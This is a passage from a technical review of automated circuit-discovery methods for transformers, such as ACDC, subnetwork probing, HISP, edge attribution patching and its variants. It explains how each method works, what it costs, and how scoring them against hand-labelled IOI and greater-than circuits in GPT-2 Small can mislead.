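R = (1/d) × Σ σ(θᵢ + 2.4 × β).

Switching off one mask with certainty lowers the penalty by λ/d. A part therefore survives, roughly, if removing it would raise the loss by more than λ/d, so λ plays much the same role as τ in ACDC. Cao and colleagues kept λ at zero for the first quarter of training, raised it steadily over the next half and then held it at its maximum.

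Conmy and colleagues made three changes to turn this into a method for finding circuits:

- They dropped the classifier, since the masks can be trained without one.
- They trained the masks to minimise KL divergence from the full model, or the same task metric as ACDC, instead of the loss on labelled examples.
- They masked the outputs of components instead of weights, and a mask of 0 now means the corrupted activation instead of zero. In between, the component outputs Z × (original activation) + (1 − Z) × (corrupted activation).

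At the end of training, Conmy and colleagues rounded every mask to 0 or 1. SP adjusts all its masks together, so unlike ACDC it doesn't depend on the order of testing. But each value of λ needs its own training run, and in one experiment they used 32 values between 0.01 and 250.

### Head importance scores

The third method in their comparison, HISP (Head Importance Score for Pruning), was meant as a baseline. Michel, Levy and Neubig had proposed it in 2019 for removing attention heads that a model could do without. In the version that Conmy and colleagues adapted, the importance of a component C is

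I(C) = average over prompts of |(C(x) − C(x′)) · ∂F/∂C(x)|,

where C(x) is its output on the original prompt, C(x′) its output on the corrupted prompt and ∂F/∂C(x) the gradient, which measures how fast the metric F changes as that output changes. A component scores highly if its output differs a lot between the two prompts and the metric is sensitive to the difference. The original formula used heads only and compared each output with zero. Conmy and colleagues extended it to the queries, keys and values of each head and to the MLPs. They also rescaled the scores within each layer. The user then keeps the k components with the highest scores.

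### From nodes to edges

SP and HISP choose nodes, while ACDC returns edges. To compare them, Conmy and colleagues counted every edge between two kept nodes as part of the SP or HISP circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that this may prevent either method from ranking the edges correctly, because two nodes can both be important while the edge between them is not.

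In the five-edge model, heads A and B both matter, so a good node method keeps both heads and all five edges. It can remove the useless edge A → output only by dropping head A, which also removes A → B. No value of λ or k can therefore produce the correct circuit, input → A → B → output.

The effect is large in GPT-2 Small. If SP kept exactly the 26 heads of the IOI circuit, with all their queries, keys and values, the conversion would produce 885 edges between those heads. Some would run directly from the Previous Token Heads to the Name Movers, a connection that the IOI team never claimed.

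Conmy and colleagues also compared the methods on nodes alone, which is fairer to SP and HISP. Miller and colleagues modified SP to learn a mask for every edge and HISP to score every edge. After this change, HISP is almost the same as edge attribution patching.

### Edge attribution patching

ACDC runs the model again to measure the effect of each deletion. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect from a gradient. Let e be the value that an edge carries on the original prompt, e′ its value on the corrupted prompt, and L the metric. Patching the edge changes the metric from L(e) to L(e′). Over a short distance, a function changes by about its slope times the distance, so

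L(e′) − L(e) ≈ (e′ − e) · ∂L/∂e.

This is the first-order Taylor approximation. Since e and e′ are vectors, the dot means multiplying entry by entry and adding the products. For the edge A → output in the example, the value changes from 1 to 0 and the slope is 0.2, which gives −0.2. This estimate is exact only because the logit difference in that model is linear in its activations.

Neel Nanda had proposed this estimate earlier in 2023 under the name attribution patching. Syed and colleagues used it to score every edge in the graph, averaged the scores over pairs of prompts, and kept the k edges with the largest absolute scores. Because they ignored the sign, the circuit can also include edges that work against the right answer.

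All the scores come from three passes through the model:

1. Run the corrupted prompts forward and save every component's output.
2. Run the original prompts forward, save the outputs again and compute the metric.
3. Run backward from the metric, as in training, to get its gradient at the input of every node.

All the edges into a node share one gradient, because the node's input is a sum and a small change to any one term changes the sum by the same amount. GPT-2 Small has 157 components that write to the residual stream (counting the starting vector) and 445 inputs that read from it. So 157 differences and 445 gradients are enough to score all 32,491 edges, by multiplying the difference at each edge's source by the gradient at its destination.

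Edge attribution patching can't use KL divergence as its metric, because KL divergence is at its minimum at the unablated model. The slope there is zero in every direction, so every edge would get a score of zero. In the five-edge example, reducing the logit difference by 0.1 gives a KL divergence of 0.0004, and reducing it by 0.2 gives 0.0017, about four times as much. As the reduction approaches zero, so does the KL divergence per unit of reduction. ACDC avoids this problem because it makes the full change and measures the result.

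Syed and colleagues therefore used the task metrics, logit difference for IOI and probability difference for greater-than. Unlike KL divergence, these metrics require the user of EAP to specify right and wrong answers. The same reasoning against KL divergence applies to HISP, which also takes its gradient at the unablated model. Conmy and colleagues nonetheless report HISP results for KL divergence, and it is unclear what gradient they used.

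### How rough the estimate is

The docstring model is small enough for researchers to patch every edge and compare the true effects with EAP's estimates. Syed and colleagues found a weak relationship, with the estimates accounting for 27% of the variation in the true effects (R² = 0.27). The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, and they concluded that EAP makes edges look about twice as important as they are.

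That conclusion is doubtful. A weak correlation is enough to flatten a fitted line. An R² of 0.27 with a slope of 0.531 implies that the estimates and the true effects had about the same spread. More likely, EAP overestimated some edges and underestimated others.

Syed and colleagues took the edges with the worst overestimates and gradually moved each activation from its original value to the corrupted one. The metric rose quickly at first and then levelled off, so a straight-line estimate from the starting point was too high. All these edges came from the embeddings, the vectors that encode the tokens and their positions. The team attributes the overestimates to a blend of two embeddings being an unusual input for the model.

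EAP matched the labelled circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. EAP can do well with inaccurate estimates because it keeps the top k edges, so it only needs to rank them correctly. For example, if three edges have true effects of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.01, and the estimates are 2.3, 0.8 and 0.05, every estimate is badly wrong but the order is right. ACDC measures effects exactly, but each measurement depends on which edges it has already deleted.

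### Integrated gradients

EAP can also miss an important edge. As *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains, if the gradient at the original activation is close to zero, the score will be small however much the activation matters. Suppose a component raises the logit difference by 3 for each unit of input up to 1, and any further input has no effect. Its input is 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching in the corrupted input would lower the logit difference by 3, but the slope at an input of 3 is zero, so EAP estimates no effect.

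*Have Faith in Faithfulness* introduced a repair called EAP-IG, where IG stands for integrated gradients, a technique from earlier work on which parts of an input matter to a model. Instead of taking one gradient at the original prompt, EAP-IG takes several on the way there from the corrupted prompt and averages them. If z and z′ are the token embeddings of the two prompts, the score of an edge into node v is

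(e′ − e) · (1/m) × Σ ∂L/∂v, with each gradient taken at z′ + (k/m)(z − z′) for k = 1, 2, …, m.

With m = 5, the component in the example gets inputs of 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3.0. The slope is 3 at the first of these and 0 at the others, so the average is 0.6 and the estimate is −3 × 0.6 = −1.8. This is still too small, but the edge no longer looks useless. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), which applies EAP-IG to how language models refuse requests, takes each gradient in the middle of a step instead of at its end. This takes no extra computation, and for smooth functions the error shrinks with the square of the number of steps. In the example, it gives −3.6, which halves the error.

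EAP-IG can use KL divergence because the blended prompts produce different outputs from the original and so have non-zero gradients. It also needs few steps, whereas integrated gradients normally take between 20 and 300. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* compared step counts from 2 to 50 on three tasks, found that every count above 2 gave similar results, and used 5. It suggests that an accurate estimate may not matter much, or that the two prompts are close together, unlike the photograph and black image that researchers often use for integrated gradients in computer vision.

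The paper also compared EAP and EAP-IG with true patching on six tasks in GPT-2 Small. EAP-IG's errors were only slightly smaller than EAP's. One reason may be that EAP-IG blends the embeddings rather than each edge's activations, so the activations deeper in the model need not move in a straight line. EAP-IG's scores correlated better with the true effects, at above 0.8 on every task, but EAP's full ranking of edges was closer to that of true patching. EAP-IG's ranking was closer only among the top 50 or so edges, yet its circuits usually reproduced the model's output better, which supports the view that the top of the ranking matters most.

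A single misranked edge can ruin a circuit. One of six tasks tested was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The keys on the cabinet are". Edge attribution patching (EAP) ranked the edge from the embeddings to MLP 0 too low, and its circuits could not do the task at all until they had 1,000 edges.

Taking the top k edges can also leave nodes with no inputs or no outputs. These nodes contribute nothing, so *Have Faith in Faithfulness* removes them. On the verb task, this left EAP's circuits of 100 and 200 edges empty. To avoid some of these nodes, the paper builds its circuits backwards from the output, at each step adding the highest-scoring edge that leads into a node already in the circuit. Every node then has a path to the output but may still lack one from the input.

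### What each method costs

| Method | Scores | User sets | Passes over the prompts in GPT-2 Small | To get a circuit of another size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Edges | τ | Up to about 32,900 forward | Run it again |
| SP | Nodes | λ | One forward and one backward per training step | Train it again |
| HISP | Nodes | k | Two forward, one backward | Change k |
| EAP | Edges | k | Two forward, one backward | Change k |
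| EAP-IG | Edges | k and m | About five forward and five backward for m = 5 | Change k |

ACDC is slow because it needs a forward pass for every edge it tests. For the IOI circuit in their main figure, Conmy and colleagues didn't separate the queries, keys and values, which cuts the graph to roughly 11,600 edges. That run took 8 minutes on an Nvidia A100, a processor built for AI work. With the inputs separated, runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours. (Miller and colleagues mention that the ACDC software includes some "direct computation" edges that theirs leaves out, which probably explains why Conmy and colleagues count slightly more edges than others do.)

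The number of forward passes in ACDC grows no faster than the square of the number of nodes, because ACDC tests each edge at most once and N nodes can have at most N(N − 1)/2 edges between them. Syed and colleagues wrongly write that it grows exponentially. If GPT-2 Small had 24 layers instead of 12, it would have 134,245 edges, about four times as many. Each pass would also take about twice as long, so the full run would take roughly eight times as long. The number of possible subgraphs does grow exponentially, but ACDC doesn't search through them all because it never goes back to an edge once it has decided on it.

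EAP needs three passes where ACDC may need more than 30,000, and one set of its scores gives circuits of every size. Miller and colleagues narrowed the gap somewhat with a version of ACDC that ran much faster than the original on a two-layer model. Its speed didn't depend on how many edges it kept, but it still has to test the edges one by one. *CircuitKIT* recommends EAP-IG as the default.

Syed and colleagues also suggest combining the two approaches, running EAP first to discard most of the edges and then ACDC on the rest, which are few enough to measure exactly. On the docstring task, this recovered the labelled circuit better than EAP alone. In larger models, finding the circuit may no longer be the slow part. When *Have Faith in Faithfulness* applied EAP and EAP-IG to models of 1.5 and 2.8 billion parameters, most of the time went into checking how well the circuits reproduced the model's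 behaviour.

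## Turning a published circuit into labels and a score

Scoring a method's answer requires labelling every edge in the model as inside or outside the circuit. The IOI and greater-than teams had published diagrams with arrows between groups of components, not labels for individual edges, so Conmy and colleagues had to decide which of the 32,923 edges in their graph each arrow stood for.

### From the IOI diagram to 1,041 edges

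They joined every head in one group to every head in the next, through whichever inputs the diagram indicated (either the queries, or the keys and values together). auto_circuit's *Ioi official*, a page of code from the software library that Miller and colleagues released, lists the arrows between groups of heads. Multiplying out the group sizes gives:

| Arrow | Inputs | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token → Induction | Keys and values | 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 |
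| Duplicate Token → S-Inhibition | Keys and values | 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 |
| Induction → S-Inhibition | Keys and values | 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 |
| S-Inhibition → Name Mover | Queries | 4 × 3 = 12 |
| S-Inhibition → Negative Name Mover | Queries | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| S-Inhibition → Backup Name Mover | Queries | 4 × 8 = 32 |

That makes 124 edges between heads. Another 45 lead from the model's input to the heads and 13 from the heads to the output, for a total of 182.

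Most of the other edges involve the MLPs. Conmy and colleagues added all connections between the MLPs and these heads, the input and the output. With 12 MLPs and 26 heads, 780 possible edges have an MLP at one or both ends, which brings the total to 962. The remaining 79 probably result from how edges are counted. The ACDC software seems to count three extra edges inside each head, which would add 78 for the 26 heads, and the last one may be the direct edge from input to output.

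By this count, 780 of the 1,041 labelled edges involve an MLP, and the IOI team had tested none of those 780 individually. Variengien later wrote that the MLPs were "always acting as black boxes" in the team's experiments. Conmy and colleagues had a good reason to include these edges. The original path patching let effects pass through MLPs between heads, so a graph with MLPs as separate nodes needs edges for those routes. But this only shows that some of the 780 edges may matter. According to comments in auto_circuit, most of them are probably unimportant, and the library offers a smaller set of labels in which MLP 0 is the only MLP. Even its standard version connects MLPs only where they lie between two groups joined by an arrow, which should give fewer than 1,041 edges. Two papers that both score against "the IOI circuit" may therefore be counting different edges as correct.

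The MLP edges have a large effect on the score. A method that returned exactly the 182 edges that don't involve an MLP would find every connection the diagram shows between the heads, the input and the output, but only 17% of the labelled edges.

The edges between heads are also less certain than they appear in the diagram. Wang and colleagues found the Previous Token Heads by patching into the keys of heads 5.5 and 6.9, which covers 4 of the 16 edges in the first row of the table. The other 12 lead to values, or to heads 5.8 and 5.9, and are in the labels because the diagram groups these heads together. About a quarter of the 124 edges lead to the Backup Name Movers, which contribute little unless someone has disabled the ordinary Name Movers.

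### The greater-than compromise

For greater-than, Conmy and colleagues used the extended circuit, which goes back to the tokens, and got 262 edges. Within each group, they connected the MLPs to one another but not the heads.

The query inputs of the heads that carry the start year were hard to label. Hanna and colleagues gave these queries the full, real sentence, so strictly speaking their circuit includes every earlier connection into the queries. For the seven heads they list, that would be 631 direct edges, more than twice as many as in the whole label set. Conmy and colleagues compromised by including only the edges from earlier MLPs.

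auto_circuit's *Greaterthan official*, which is based on the ACDC code, shows some odd consequences. Hanna and colleagues left MLP 5 out of their circuit, but the edge from MLP 5 to the query of head 6.9 now counts as correct. An edge from a head in layer 4 to the same query counts as wrong, although the circuit that Hanna and colleagues tested included it. The code also connects the MLPs in layers 0 to 8 to one another, which brings in MLPs 4, 5, 6 and 7, none of them among the eight in the published circuit.

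### Positions, templates and ablations

Conmy and colleagues' graph has no token positions, so head 2.2 gets one label for every position, although the IOI circuit includes it only at the word after the first "John". This loses information about heads that do more than one job. One head in the docstring model has two functions at different positions, and Conmy and colleagues note that ACDC's output cannot separate them. They merged positions for that model to save time, since the prompts are long.

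Miller and colleagues complain that researchers tested discovery methods against circuits like IOI without considering details such as token positions. Their library can restore these positions for IOI, though the programmer notes in a code comment that they are based on his or her own reading of the IOI paper. For greater-than, the library specifies no positions, so a labelled edge counts as part of the circuit at every token.

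The prompts changed too. Instead of the original 15 templates, Conmy and colleagues' 50 prompts use only one, a sentence about giving someone a bottle of milk. The full model's average logit difference was 4.11 on these prompts, compared with 3.56 in the original work. If each template uses a slightly different circuit, as the IOI team suspected, a method could correctly find the circuit for this template and still lose marks against labels that describe an average over all 15. (The greater-than task has only one template, so this problem doesn't arise there.)

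The ablations also differ. The IOI team used averages at specific tokens, while the automated methods usually use values from another prompt at every token. Miller and colleagues compared seven circuit studies and found that no two used the same combination of choices.

### Position-aware discovery

In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) restore token positions to the search. They argue that ignoring positions can distort the ranking of edges in two ways. First, effects can cancel out, so an edge that scores 100 at one token and −100 at another has a total of zero and looks useless. Second, an edge with small effects at many tokens can outrank one with a large effect at a single token.

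To measure how much cancellation matters for IOI in GPT-2 Small, they ranked the edges with and without it and compared the top 1% of each ranking. The two lists differed in 17.1% of their edges, compared with 3.9% when only the sample of prompts changed. A similar test for the second problem gave 17.5% and 3.6%.

Their method, PEAP, is a version of edge attribution patching in which every component has a separate node at each token. Most edges join components at the same token, and PEAP scores these as ordinary edge attribution patching does. Attention also moves information between tokens, which requires a new kind of edge. To score the edge that carries a head's value from token 3 to token 7, PEAP replaces the value at token 3 with the corrupted one, recomputes the head's output at token 7, and multiplies the change by the gradient there. It scores the edges for keys and queries the same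 way. On IOI prompts with the indirect object first, the graph has about 593,000 edges on average, about 18 times as many as the graph without positions.

Averaging scores over prompts now requires each position to mean the same thing in every prompt. Haklay and colleagues solve this with a schema, which divides every prompt into labelled spans. "War" and "Black Plague" can then both fill the subject span, even though they differ in length. A language model can write and apply the schema, and the resulting circuits did about as well as those from human-written schemas. But the spans must always come in the same order, so the team had to split IOI into two datasets by which name comes first.

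On greater-than, PEAP's circuits reproduced the model's answers about as well as ordinary EAP circuits with orders of magnitude more edges. Part of this gain presumably comes from counting each edge without a position once per token, but the prompts have only 12 tokens, so this would explain only a factor of roughly 12. Haklay and colleagues judged their circuits by the model's output, not by the hand-made labels. Scoring PEAP against the labels would require a version of them that includes positions, such as the one in auto_circuit.

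### Counting hits and false alarms

Once every edge has a label, a discovery method can be scored like any yes-or-no classifier. The true-positive rate is the share of items in the published circuit that the method returns, and the false-positive rate is the share of items outside it that the method returns. Conmy and colleagues' main example of an IOI circuit contains nine heads, all among the 26 in the published circuit. Its true-positive rate for heads is therefore 9/26, or 35%, and its false-positive rate is 0/118, or zero.

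For edges, a small false-positive rate can mean many wrong edges. IOI has 32,923 − 1,041 = 31,882 unlabelled edges, so a rate of 1% means about 319 wrong edges. For greater-than, 1% means about 327, which is more than the 262 edges in the whole labelled circuit.

Each setting of τ, λ or k gives one pair of rates. Plotting the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for all settings produces a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under the curve (AUC) summarises the method's performance in one number. For a method that ranks every edge, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen labelled edge ranks above a randomly chosen unlabelled one.

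Each run of ACDC or subnetwork probing gives a separate circuit rather than a ranking of every edge, so the curve has gaps. Conmy and colleagues kept only the runs that no other run beat on both rates. They filled the gaps pessimistically, by holding the curve at the lower true-positive rate until it reaches the next point.

Suppose a method has two settings, one with a false-positive rate of 0.01 and a true-positive rate of 0.5, and the other with rates of 0.05 and 0.8. Its ROC curve includes these two points and the end points (0, 0) and (1, 1), which correspond to returning nothing and returning everything.

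- With pessimistic steps, the area is 0.01 × 0 + 0.04 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.78.
- With straight lines, it is 0.01 × 0.25 + 0.04 × 0.65 + 0.95 × 0.9 ≈ 0.88.

The same two circuits score 0.78 or 0.88, depending on how their points are joined. With pessimistic steps, running more settings can also raise the score. Adding a third run at (0.2, 0.9) would raise it from 0.78 to 0.86 without any change to the first two circuits. This puts ACDC and subnetwork probing, which need a new run for every point, at a disadvantage to HISP and EAP, which don't.

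With pessimistic steps, an AUC below 0.5 doesn't show that a method is worse than chance. A method that guesses at random and has one setting, at (0.5, 0.5), gets 0.25. Even the nine-head circuit, which contains no wrong heads, would get only 0.35 if it were the only run.

### Precision, and where the area comes from

Someone who wants to study a circuit will probably care more about precision, the share of returned edges that are correct. Precision depends on how rare the labelled edges are. They make up 3.2% of the graph for IOI and 0.8% for greater-than, so the same point on the ROC curve means something different for each task:

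| False-positive rate | True-positive rate | IOI edges | Greater-than edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 520 right, 319 wrong: 62% precision | 131 right, 327 wrong: 29% precision |
| 5% | 80% | 833 right, 1,594 wrong: 34% precision | 210 right, 1,633 wrong: 11% precision |

About nine in ten of the edges returned for greater-than are wrong at the second of these points, despite an AUC of 0.78.

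False-positive rates above 5% account for 0.76 of the 0.78 area under the curve. At a rate of 5%, a circuit for IOI has about 2,400 edges, more than twice as many as the labelled circuit, and circuits at higher rates are larger still. Hardly anyone would try to interpret circuits that large. Conmy and colleagues say that circuits with more than a tenth of the model's edges probably don't matter much for circuit discovery, yet such circuits supply most of the points on their curves. The AUC therefore depends mostly on how high the curve is when the circuits become too large to use.

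### Nodes or edges

Scoring nodes instead of edges can change the result a good deal. In Conmy and colleagues' experiments, HISP's AUC on IOI was 0.79 for edges and 0.67 for nodes, with KL divergence as the metric.

Node labels are closer to what the IOI team tested, since it ablated heads and not edges. Positive labels are also less rare among nodes than among edges. Among the 144 heads, a false-positive rate of 5% means about six wrong heads, and with a true-positive rate of 80% the precision would be 78%. Node scores can therefore show whether a method finds the right heads, but not whether it connects them correctly, because two circuits with the same heads get the same score even if their wiring is completely different.

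Edge scores compensate for this poorly. Imagine a method that finds all 26 heads and all 12 MLPs but has no information about the connections, so it returns every edge between them. It would recover all the labelled edges, along with about 807 unlabelled ones. Of these, 761 run between heads, so only 124 of its 885 head-to-head edges would be correct. But 807 out of 31,882 is a false-positive rate of only 2.5%, and the AUC would be about 0.97.

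Edge scores suit methods like ACDC and EAP, which decide on each edge separately, as long as one also checks precision and the edges between heads. A method can get a high edge AUC just by finding the right nodes.

Syed and colleagues used the same labels and computed the AUC over all values of k. They acknowledge that circuits found by humans are imperfect and say this adds noise to the measurement. But if most of the MLP edges in the IOI labels are in fact unimportant, the errors would not average out over many edges as noise does, because they would all bias the score towards methods that return many connections to MLPs.

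## How much of the labelled circuits the methods recover

In the first comparison, from 2023, ACDC matched both labelled circuits better than subnetwork probing (SP) and HISP did, as long as it used KL divergence and resample ablation. Conmy and colleagues repeated the comparison with zero ablation and with the task metrics, which are logit difference for IOI and probability difference for greater-than. They report these AUCs:

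| Task | Ablation | Metric | ACDC, edges | SP, edges | HISP, edges | ACDC, nodes | SP, nodes | HISP, nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Resample | KL divergence | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 | 0.880 | 0.842 | 0.668 |
| IOI | Resample | Task metric | 0.589 | 0.707 | 0.836 | 0.777 | 0.797 | 0.728 |
| IOI | Zero | KL divergence | 0.539 | 0.486 | 0.792 | 0.458 | 0.605 | 0.671 |
| IOI | Zero | Task metric | 0.447 | 0.393 | 0.836 | 0.424 | 0.479 | 0.728 |
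| Greater-than | Resample | KL divergence | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 | 0.890 | 0.827 | 0.642 |
| Greater-than | Resample | Task metric | 0.461 | 0.812 | 0.706 | 0.766 | 0.811 | 0.631 |
| Greater-than | Zero | KL divergence | 0.701 | 0.163 | 0.693 | 0.887 | 0.134 | 0.642 |
| Greater-than | Zero | Task metric | 0.491 | 0.639 | 0.706 | 0.783 | 0.522 | 0.631 |

With KL divergence and resample ablation, ACDC's edge score is about 0.05 above SP's on both tasks. But ACDC has the best edge score in only three of the eight rows. SP has the best in one, and HISP, which was meant as a baseline, in four.

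HISP benefits here from a curve without gaps. Its scores hardly change between the two ablations, and most are identical to three decimals. This is odd because HISP compares a component's output with its corrupted value in one case and with zero in the other, which should change at least some rankings. Both sets of results may have used the same HISP rankings, so the table is only weak evidence that HISP works well with zero ablation.

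### What lowers ACDC's score

Switching from KL divergence to the task metric lowers ACDC's score by 0.28 on IOI and 0.39 on greater-than. With a task metric, ACDC tends to delete labelled edges that work against the right answer. On IOI, some small circuits reached logit differences above 15, while the full model's average on those prompts was 4.11. HISP avoids the problem because it ignores the sign of an effect, and its IOI score is higher with logit difference than with KL divergence. SP's score also falls on IOI but not on greater-than, and it isn't clear why.

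Zero ablation also lowers the scores, but unevenly. On greater-than with KL divergence, ACDC's edge score falls from 0.853 to 0.701 while its node score barely changes, so it finds the right components about as well as before but recovers the connections between them less well. On IOI, the node score falls too, from 0.880 to 0.458.

In compiled transformers, whose circuits are known for certain, ACDC does better with zero ablation than with corrupted activations. With zero ablation, it recovered the circuits of two such models perfectly. With corrupted activations, it scored 0.679 on the model that computes the proportion of "x" in a list and 0.200 on the one that reverses lists. Conmy and colleagues also had to randomise the position encodings in the corrupted runs, because otherwise ACDC found none of the components that depend only on position. Someone who chose an ablation by testing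 it on compiled models would therefore have picked the one that does worse in GPT-2 Small.

(The text of the paper names the list-reversing model as one of three tasks on which ACDC scored highest, but its table gives ACDC 0.200 and HISP 0.577. The third task on which ACDC leads is docstring, with 0.982.)

### The 68-edge circuit

An AUC summarises a whole sweep of thresholds, and a single circuit of manageable size recovers much less than a high AUC might suggest. In one IOI run with KL divergence and a threshold of 0.00398, ACDC kept 443 edges. There are 1,041 labelled edges, so this circuit could contain at most 43% of them, and it also included several heads that are not in the labelled circuit.

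The paper's best-known result is also about a single circuit. According to the abstract, ACDC rediscovered all five component types in the greater-than circuit and kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges, all of which earlier work had found by hand. On average, 68 edges chosen at random would include at most one labelled edge, so chance clearly doesn't explain the result.

But the labelled circuit has 262 edges, so ACDC found 26% of them. It could still find all five types, because finding one member of a type counts as finding the type. "Found by hand" also slightly overstates the earlier work, because Conmy and colleagues drew up the edge labels themselves and included connections between MLPs that Hanna and colleagues never claimed.

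It is surprising that all 68 edges this run returned were correct, because the run used probability difference. With that metric, ACDC's AUC on greater-than is only 0.461, lower than the roughly 0.5 that a random ranking of the edges would get.

The AUC is the average height of the ROC curve. The 68-edge circuit has a false-positive rate of 0 and a true-positive rate of 0.26. If it were the only run, the pessimistic rule for filling gaps would keep the curve at 0.26 almost to the end, giving an AUC of 0.26. The other runs in the sweep raise the AUC to 0.461.

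They probably can't raise it much further because of how ACDC uses the metric. At any positive threshold, ACDC deletes an edge if removing that edge leaves the probability difference unchanged or improves it. Lowering the threshold doesn't bring such edges back, so the sweep may never produce the very large circuits that fill the right-hand side of the plot. Suppose the most complete run found 46% of the labelled edges with hardly any false positives. The curve would stay at 46% across the plot, for an AUC of about 0.46, even though every circuit in the sweep was quite precise.

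A much worse method could get the same AUC. If ACDC had found the first 26% of the labelled circuit, then nothing more until its false-positive rate reached 73%, and then all the rest, its AUC would also be about 0.46.

The 68-edge run used a threshold of 0.01585, or 10 to the power of −1.8, which looks like one point on an evenly spaced logarithmic grid. The result shows that a small ACDC circuit can be free of false positives, but not that ACDC recovers most of the greater-than circuit. It also doesn't show that users could find the right threshold for a new task, where they would have no labels to check against.

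### Edge attribution patching

Syed and colleagues used the same labels to compare edge attribution patching (EAP) with ACDC. EAP had the largest area under the curve on two of three tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence had the largest on the third. The third task is most likely docstring, where ACDC's area of 0.982 left little room for improvement.

If so, EAP beat ACDC on both IOI and greater-than. Syed and colleagues present this comparison as curves, but the earlier table lets us roughly estimate EAP's edge AUC. If their ACDC curves match those of Conmy and colleagues, EAP's edge AUC must be above 0.869 on IOI and 0.853 on greater-than.

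EAP does this with the task metrics, which work badly for ACDC. EAP's curve has no gaps, so some of its lead over ACDC may come from the way the curves are drawn. A fairer test would run ACDC at as many thresholds as EAP has values of k, but that would take a great deal of compute.

Syed and colleagues conclude that EAP outperforms all earlier methods, on the grounds that ACDC had already beaten SP and HISP. This is reasonable for the two tasks on which EAP beat ACDC with KL divergence, since neither SP nor HISP reached ACDC's best score in any setting. It doesn't follow for the task that EAP lost. If that task is docstring, SP's score of up to 0.942 could be above or below EAP's.

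They also looked at EAP's scores for individual edges on IOI. Labelled edges tended to score further from zero than unlabelled ones, and only six unlabelled edges scored above 0.25 or below −0.25. At either threshold, EAP predicts that patching the edge would change the logit difference by 0.25, or roughly 6 to 7% of the full model's value. Six false positives would be excellent if hundreds of labelled edges scored as far from zero, but poor if only ten did. The count shows that EAP rarely gives an unlabelled edge a large score, but is weak evidence of how many of the 1,041 labelled edges EAP would find.

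### Later methods

Researchers proposed several alternatives in 2024. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them, contextual decomposition (CD-T), as a method that splits every activation into a relevant and an irrelevant part and follows both forwards through the model, without gradients or corrupted prompts. Another, Edge Pruning, uses gradient descent to learn which edges to remove. Other researchers built circuits from the features of sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to break a model's activations into simpler parts. These features are much smaller units than attention heads, so researchers must decide which head each feature belongs to before they can compare such a circuit with the IOI labels.

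Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, whose paper they also posted online in February 2026, replace corrupted prompts with noise. For each attention head they compute

new output = λ × (original output) + (1 − λ) × noise,

where the noise has the same mean and variance as the head's own outputs across a batch of prompts. They train the λ values of all heads together. One part of the objective keeps the KL divergence from the full model small, and another penalises the information that gets through, which pushes λ down. The heads with the highest λ form the circuit. This is close to SP, except that SP mixes in the activation from a corrupted prompt and uses a different penalty.

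Bian and colleagues compared IBCircuit with SP, ACDC and a node version of attribution patching, scoring them on nodes. They varied the circuit's size from 10% to 100% of the nodes in steps of 10%. IBCircuit had the best curve on IOI but did worse than ACDC on greater-than. They don't report AUC values. The curves don't cover circuits as small as ACDC's nine-head one, because 10% of GPT-2 Small's heads is about 14.

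They suggest that greater-than is harder for IBCircuit because the task has no single right answer. This isn't very convincing, because IBCircuit is trained to reproduce the model's whole output distribution and isn't given the right answer on either task. The cause may instead be that its node version adds noise only to attention heads, while greater-than depends mostly on MLPs.

IBCircuit recovered the IOI circuit slightly less well when trained without the penalty, and far less well when trained without the KL term. Most of its success on these labels therefore comes from matching the model's output, which SP and ACDC also aim to do.

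### Six methods and 15 heads

Seth and colleagues ran six methods on IOI in July 2026 to validate their CircuitKIT software. They used 256 prompts to find each circuit, took the 15 highest-scoring nodes from each method, and counted how many were among 15 "canonical" heads from the IOI circuit. EAP-GP, one of the six, is a variant of EAP-IG that replaces the straight path between the two prompts with one that adapts to the model. They report the results as fractions, which correspond to these counts:

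| Method | Canonical heads found, out of 15 | Share | Run time in seconds, including evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-GP | 10 | 67% | 140 |
| EAP | 9 | 60% | 66 |
| EAP-IG | 9 | 60% | 87 |
| IBCircuit | 5 | 33% | 63 |
| ACDC | 2 | 13% | 3,322 |
| CD-T | 0 | 0% | 25 |

Picking 15 nodes at random from the model's 144 heads and 12 MLPs would yield 1.4 canonical heads on average. ACDC found two, which is no better than chance and hard to reconcile with its node AUC of 0.880 in 2023. Seth and colleagues attribute the low score to the set-up, because ACDC returns a variable number of edges, which they had to convert into a ranking of nodes with a fixed cut-off. Their version of ACDC also seems to use a different rule than the original for deleting edges.

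ACDC's recovery rate also depends on whether it is measured against the 15-head list or the full 26-head circuit. ACDC's top nodes include a full row of heads in layer 10. If that means all the heads from 10.0 to 10.11, six of them are in the 26-head circuit, four as Backup Name Movers. ACDC would then have found at least 23% of the full circuit, compared with 13% of the 15-head list. A complete layer also looks more like the result of tied scores than a finding about the model.

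CD-T's score of zero is even less informative. Twelve of its 15 nodes are MLPs, which can't match a list that contains only heads. The other three are heads, and if three heads were chosen at random, the most likely result would also be no canonical ones. Wang and colleagues left MLPs out of the IOI circuit without showing that they were irrelevant, so a score of zero doesn't mean that CD-T picked the wrong components. CD-T might well score much higher against the edge labels of Conmy and colleagues, 780 of which involve an MLP.

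EAP and its variants did best in this comparison, and differences of one head between them mean little because each method ran only once. Against all 26 heads, EAP would find somewhere between 9 and 14, or 35% to 54%. (It can't find more than 14 because it spends one of its 15 places on MLP 0.)

### Heads among thousands of neurons

Zheng, He and colleagues (2027), in *S³martCirc*, a paper that became available in September 2026, ahead of its official publication date, search for important nodes and their functions at the same time. Each node gets three learned numbers: the probability that it is unimportant, that it mainly passes information on, and that it transforms information. Training alternates between two steps:

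1. Adjust the probabilities so that the circuit reproduces the full model's output and also predicts the right answer.
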